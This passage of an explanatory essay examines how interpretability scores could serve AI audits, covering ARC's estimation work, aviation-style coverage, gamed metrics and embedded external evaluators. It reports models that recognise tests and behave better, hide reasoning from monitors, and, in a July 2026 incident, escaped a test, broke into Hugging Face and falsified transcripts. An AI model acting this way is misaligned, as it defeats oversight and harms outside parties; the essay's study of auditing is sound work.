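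Adding an explanation's own surprise to the surprise it leaves unexplained addresses the problem of vague hypotheses in causal scrubbing. A vague explanation has little surprise of its own but leaves a lot unexplained, while unnecessary detail increases the total. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only slightly more than that from the remainder, so it is hardly worth including until someone notices the other pattern.

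For a trained network, the Center counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly, so this final judgement is still informal.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the method to networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

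| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The explanation of the smallest network has about 40 bits of surprise. Checks with two possible outcomes, such as whether a parameter is positive, contribute 18 bits. The other 22 come from two pairs of numbers that each agree to within about 1 part in 2,000. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy is almost exact, so hardly any surprise remains. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training needed.

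Researchers could describe five of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter network, including one that roughly tracks the largest number so far. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have more tangled connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

This explanation would be 31% complete by a count of neurons. It is inadequate by the Center's standard, because nobody could use it to calculate the network's accuracy well. At the end of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented this collection of models as "uninterpreted".

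### Competing with random sampling

Since full understanding is so hard to reach, the Alignment Research Center now mostly uses an easier test. An estimate calculated from a network's structure passes if it is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, it is always possible to pass this test.

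If it is, the benefit could be greatest for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the probability that all three occur together. An auditor who knew how the conditions combine could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

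By late 2025, the Center had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems involving random objects. It had also made partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gave the fullest results for untrained networks, whose parameters are random. Its method starts with the average and spread of the inputs and the relationships between them, then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

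It was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. By the 3/n rule, 5,695 samples without a failure would only show that the probability is below about 1 in 1,900. However, the 3/n rule holds for any network, while Wu and colleagues' results are averages over random networks and don't guarantee an accurate estimate for a particular one.

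Estimation is much harder for a trained network because training gives its parameters structure. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be far more difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate. The Center's researchers have also spent little time on real-world inputs, such as users' prompts.

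Doing better than sampling doesn't necessarily show understanding either. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average activations of random networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than random sampling by using the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network. The Center's conjecture rules out such shortcuts by requiring the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. But the Center has no formal definition of the term.

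Nothing of this kind works yet for large language models. Christiano notes that anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves simple maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Even if the method succeeds, an outside auditor might not be able to use it on a finished model. The explanations are meant for algorithms and could be as large and as hard to read as the network. The Center also expects to have to watch the network during training, because a finished network's parameters could contain structure that no practical analysis would find.

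## What an auditor has to show and how a score can help

Most claims an auditor can make about a model don't require a complete explanation of it. An auditor might suspect, for example, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A named mechanism is present | The model recognises tests, and this changes its answers | A way to detect the mechanism, and an intervention on it that changes behaviour as predicted |
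| A named mechanism is absent | The model does not recognise tests | A search of every place the mechanism could be, with a method known to find such mechanisms |
| Nothing dangerous is present | The model has no harmful hidden behaviour of any kind | A complete explanation, and a standard for what counts as dangerous |
| The developer looked hard enough | The developer would probably have found such a behaviour | Records of the search, and its success rate on planted faults |

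An auditor can show that a mechanism is present by understanding only 1% of the network, if that 1% contains the mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. They confirmed these cases with independent methods, which matters because a fluent description can be wrong.

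Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example of the intervention in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, because the model had realised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again without having to explain the rest of the network.

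### Why absence is harder to show

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and then looks for it without success. (Assume the search never raises a false alarm.)

| Chance that the search finds the behaviour if it is there | Chance that it is there after an unsuccessful search |
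|---|---|
| 11% | 9.0% |
| 45% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Szablewski and colleagues measured the 11% rate for one tool on their most realistic planted faults. At that rate, the auditor learns almost nothing from the search.

The completeness of an explanation limits how often an auditor can find a hidden behaviour. If the explanation covers 90% of the places where the behaviour could be, and the auditor recognises covered behaviours half of the time, the search succeeds 45% of the time. Even an auditor who always recognised them could not do better than 90%. The real limit may be lower, since a hidden behaviour could easily be in a part of the network that is hard to explain.

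It is harder still to show that nothing dangerous is present, because nobody can measure a success rate on kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. Nanda says that interpretability researchers were long attached to the idea of reverse engineering a whole model to "say for sure there's no deception there". Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the field, and that risk is greatest when an auditor claims that nothing dangerous is present.

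Auditors in practice are choosing narrower claims. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is assessing four claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
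3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The first three are claims that something is absent, though not that the network lacks a mechanism for subversion. The second and third concern what models did in particular tests or in recorded use, so an auditor can check them without examining the network's internals. The fourth is about a detection rate, which planted faults can help measure.

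### How civil aviation uses coverage

Aviation regulators can't observe very low failure rates directly either, because testing would take far too long. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It mostly asks for evidence about how the developers worked, and coverage has a limited role in it:

1. Developers write requirements for the software and record which code implements each one.
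2. Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs.
3. A reviewer checks that every requirement has adequate tests.
4. The team runs those tests and measures structural coverage, the share of the code's statements or decisions that they exercise.
5. The team explains every gap in the coverage.

The required coverage depends on the worst harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft needs MC/DC, which includes showing that each condition can change its decision. Less critical software needs only decision or statement coverage, and software whose failure would have only minor effects needs no structural coverage.

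Suppose the refund program from the second section has an extra line that refuses refunds on tickets above 500 coins. The requirements don't mention such a limit, and the tests written from them use cheaper tickets, so the line never runs. The team then has to find out why:

- **A test is missing.** The requirements do mention expensive tickets, but nobody tested one. The team adds the test.
- **A requirement is missing.** The company does have this limit, but nobody wrote it down. The team adds the requirement and then the test.
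- **The code should not be there.** The team removes it.
- **The code is deliberately inactive.** It might belong to another railway that uses the same software. The team shows that it can't run here by accident.

The team must not write a test that runs the line and expects whatever result the line produces. Such a test would raise coverage, but it would take its expected result from the code, which is the mistake that language models made in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

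DO-178C therefore requires developers to check the requirements and the code against each other. They look for requirements with no matching code, such as the dog tickets that the programmer forgot, and for code that no requirement calls for, which is the closest thing in ordinary software to a hidden behaviour in a network. The coverage percentage matters less than the explanations for the gaps, so a team with 97% coverage and a good reason for every gap is in a better position than a team with 99% that can't explain the remaining 1%.

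This process can still miss faults. If the requirement is wrong, the tests will check for the wrong result. Coverage also doesn't reveal that line 4 subtracts 10 coins when it should halve the price, although a tester who reads the words "half the price" has good reason to try several prices.

### What could serve as requirements for a language model

Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An auditor could use these documents to write tests, much as Tambon and colleagues chose tests to cover the written request for a program. Linking the documents to parts of the network is much harder. A programmer can record the purpose of a line of code when writing it, but training produces components with no record of what they are for.

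An auditor could still try the aviation procedure in reverse, by asking which requirement each explained component serves. Suppose a component recognises tests. No specification requires that, so the component is like the extra line in the refund program. Similarly, when developers add a requirement that doesn't follow from the system's requirements, DO-178C requires them to report it to the people who assess the system's safety. An AI developer could do the same with every component that serves no written requirement.

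Most components do things no specification mentions, such as keeping track of grammar. To account for these, the developer would need broad requirements such as "write fluent English", but nearly any component that responds to words could count as serving that requirement, including one that responds to a secret password. A component count also can't show that the model satisfies a prohibition such as "never help with a cyberattack", because no particular component implements it.

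A count of neurons or parameter components suits this procedure better than variance explained or loss recovered, because it leaves a list of unexplained items that someone can investigate one by one. The other two measures leave only a total, such as 0.3 nats of unrecovered loss, which nobody can justify item by item.

### When the score becomes a target

Suppose a regulator requires developers to explain 90% of a model's features. A model has 1,000 features, of which 900 take an hour each to explain and 100 take 50 hours each. Explaining all of them takes 5,900 hours, but a team that starts with the easy ones reaches the target after 900 hours, about 15% of the work, without explaining any of the hard ones. If features with several roles are both the hardest to explain and the most likely to hide a fault, the team can meet the target while skipping the features that most need checking.

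The team can save more time by accepting vague explanations. "Text about money" takes less work than "amounts in an invoice that don't add up", and it may get a similar score if the test doesn't penalise explanations for being too broad. A count of labels would even include Bushnaq and colleagues' "lack of clear pattern".

None of this requires bad intentions. No regulator had set Nanda's team a target, but he says they spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve scores for how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a model in an interpretable way. They could raise the scores, but he doesn't think he learned much in that period. The team became more productive when they started asking what they could do with the technique.

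### Safeguards for a score

The simplest safeguard is to test explanations on inputs their authors have not seen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that explanations that fit the original text can fail on new text. An auditor can also choose unusual inputs, such as text in other languages or from long agentic tasks. The auditor needs a fresh supply of inputs, because the developer learns something about them from every reported result, which gradually makes them less useful.

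The auditor should choose the baseline too, since a developer would presumably pick the one that gives the highest score. The auditor can also ask for the raw losses and for the score of a control with random parts.

Another safeguard is preregistration. The developer and the auditor write down the method and the pass mark before anyone calculates a score. They would have to fix the list of items, the exclusions, the ablation, the sample of inputs and the threshold. Otherwise, a developer can try several methods and report the best result. If there are ten reasonable methods, and an inadequate explanation has a 20% chance of passing each one independently, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Real methods would overlap, which lowers the figure, but the developer would still benefit from trying several.

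An auditor who can't check every explanation can check a random sample. If all 60 explanations in a sample pass a strict test, the 3/n rule from the last section gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the explanations would fail it. The test has to catch explanations that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. It would also be sensible to take separate samples of the features that took longest to explain and of those the team left out as unimportant.

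These safeguards make a score less misleading, but using it as evidence about faults would still require an experiment with planted faults like the one described earlier. Until somebody runs that experiment, a regulator would have no empirical basis for choosing a threshold of 90% over 80% or 99%.

### The dispute over full understanding

Two leading industry teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution it could measure. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

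Nanda argues that researchers fool themselves easily, so they need objective tasks to test whether a finding is true and useful. His team lets people follow their curiosity but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found something that helps with such a task. When his team tested sparse autoencoders this way, the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. An auditor who already suspects something specific may therefore not need a dictionary of features.

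Lindsey stresses urgency because developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what models write, including their written reasoning, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, but tools that translate activations into text are improving. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

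The best recent case for ambition is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. In it, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. In a well-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense. Many researchers blamed superposition, but Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

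If he is right, researchers could count neurons and avoid choosing a dictionary size. His view conflicts with the poor results on GPT-2 XL, although some of the difference could come from better tools.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on language models and found neurons to be sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They had AI agents write the descriptions, then checked them in several ways, such as using them to predict activations and to write new inputs that should activate the neuron. They also compared neurons with random directions, a kind of control that many earlier studies lacked.

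Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and an auditor would need more than interpretable neurons. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly all the time, but a fault could occur in the rare case it omits. Even a description of every neuron would not show how the neurons combine, which Merry and colleagues treat as a separate kind of coverage.

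The two sides disagree more about what is worth attempting than about the evidence so far. Practical methods can show that a mechanism is present and improve a developer's search. They offer no obvious way to show that something nobody has named is absent, and Nanda doesn't claim otherwise. Showing that still requires the ambitious programme to succeed. But a team with limited time can reasonably decide that catching some dangerous behaviour this year is worth more than a small chance of ruling it all out later.

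### What outside evaluators can see now

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table compares the announced access with what the measures in earlier sections require.

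| Evaluator | Main access | Scores it could calculate |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, on terms like an employee's | Most of them, if the tools include those for reading and changing activations |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Variance explained, loss recovered, circuit scores, counts of explained neurons |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Limits on failure rates, and most others if it gets the checkpoints' parameters |
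| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, with records of behaviour | Limits on failure rates in that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning, past transcripts | Limits on failure rates |

Most of the table depends on whether an evaluator can read a model's activations or only run the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts can count failures, but can't calculate any score that involves replacing activations. Goodfire has the most suitable access, but its work is aimed at monitoring and debugging a training run, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's listed aims for the assessors don't include measuring how completely anyone understands its models.

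Auditors also have little time and limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff have six weeks and that their access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers were concerned the limits could prevent Apollo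 from reaching a definite finding.

Conversations and internal messages are important for judging whether the developer looked hard enough, though they wouldn't help calculate a completeness measure. An engineer might mention, for example, that the team tried three autoencoders and reported the best.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no access to the main model's internals and couldn't even send it prompts. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.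 Henry acknowledges that existing interpretability tools work poorly on long agent tasks, so better access might not have been enough.

The model in that incident was a research model not meant for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the final version of a model will miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. A completeness measure has the same limitation, because it applies only to the version that somebody explained. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but its agreement doesn't allow it to publish results about such models.

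Developers can also remove confidential details from what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights to explain how redactions affect their findings. Developers would probably not need to redact a completeness score such as 95%, since the number reveals nothing confidential. The list of features, the baseline and the unexplained remainder are more sensitive, and without them readers couldn't tell what the 95% was a percentage of.
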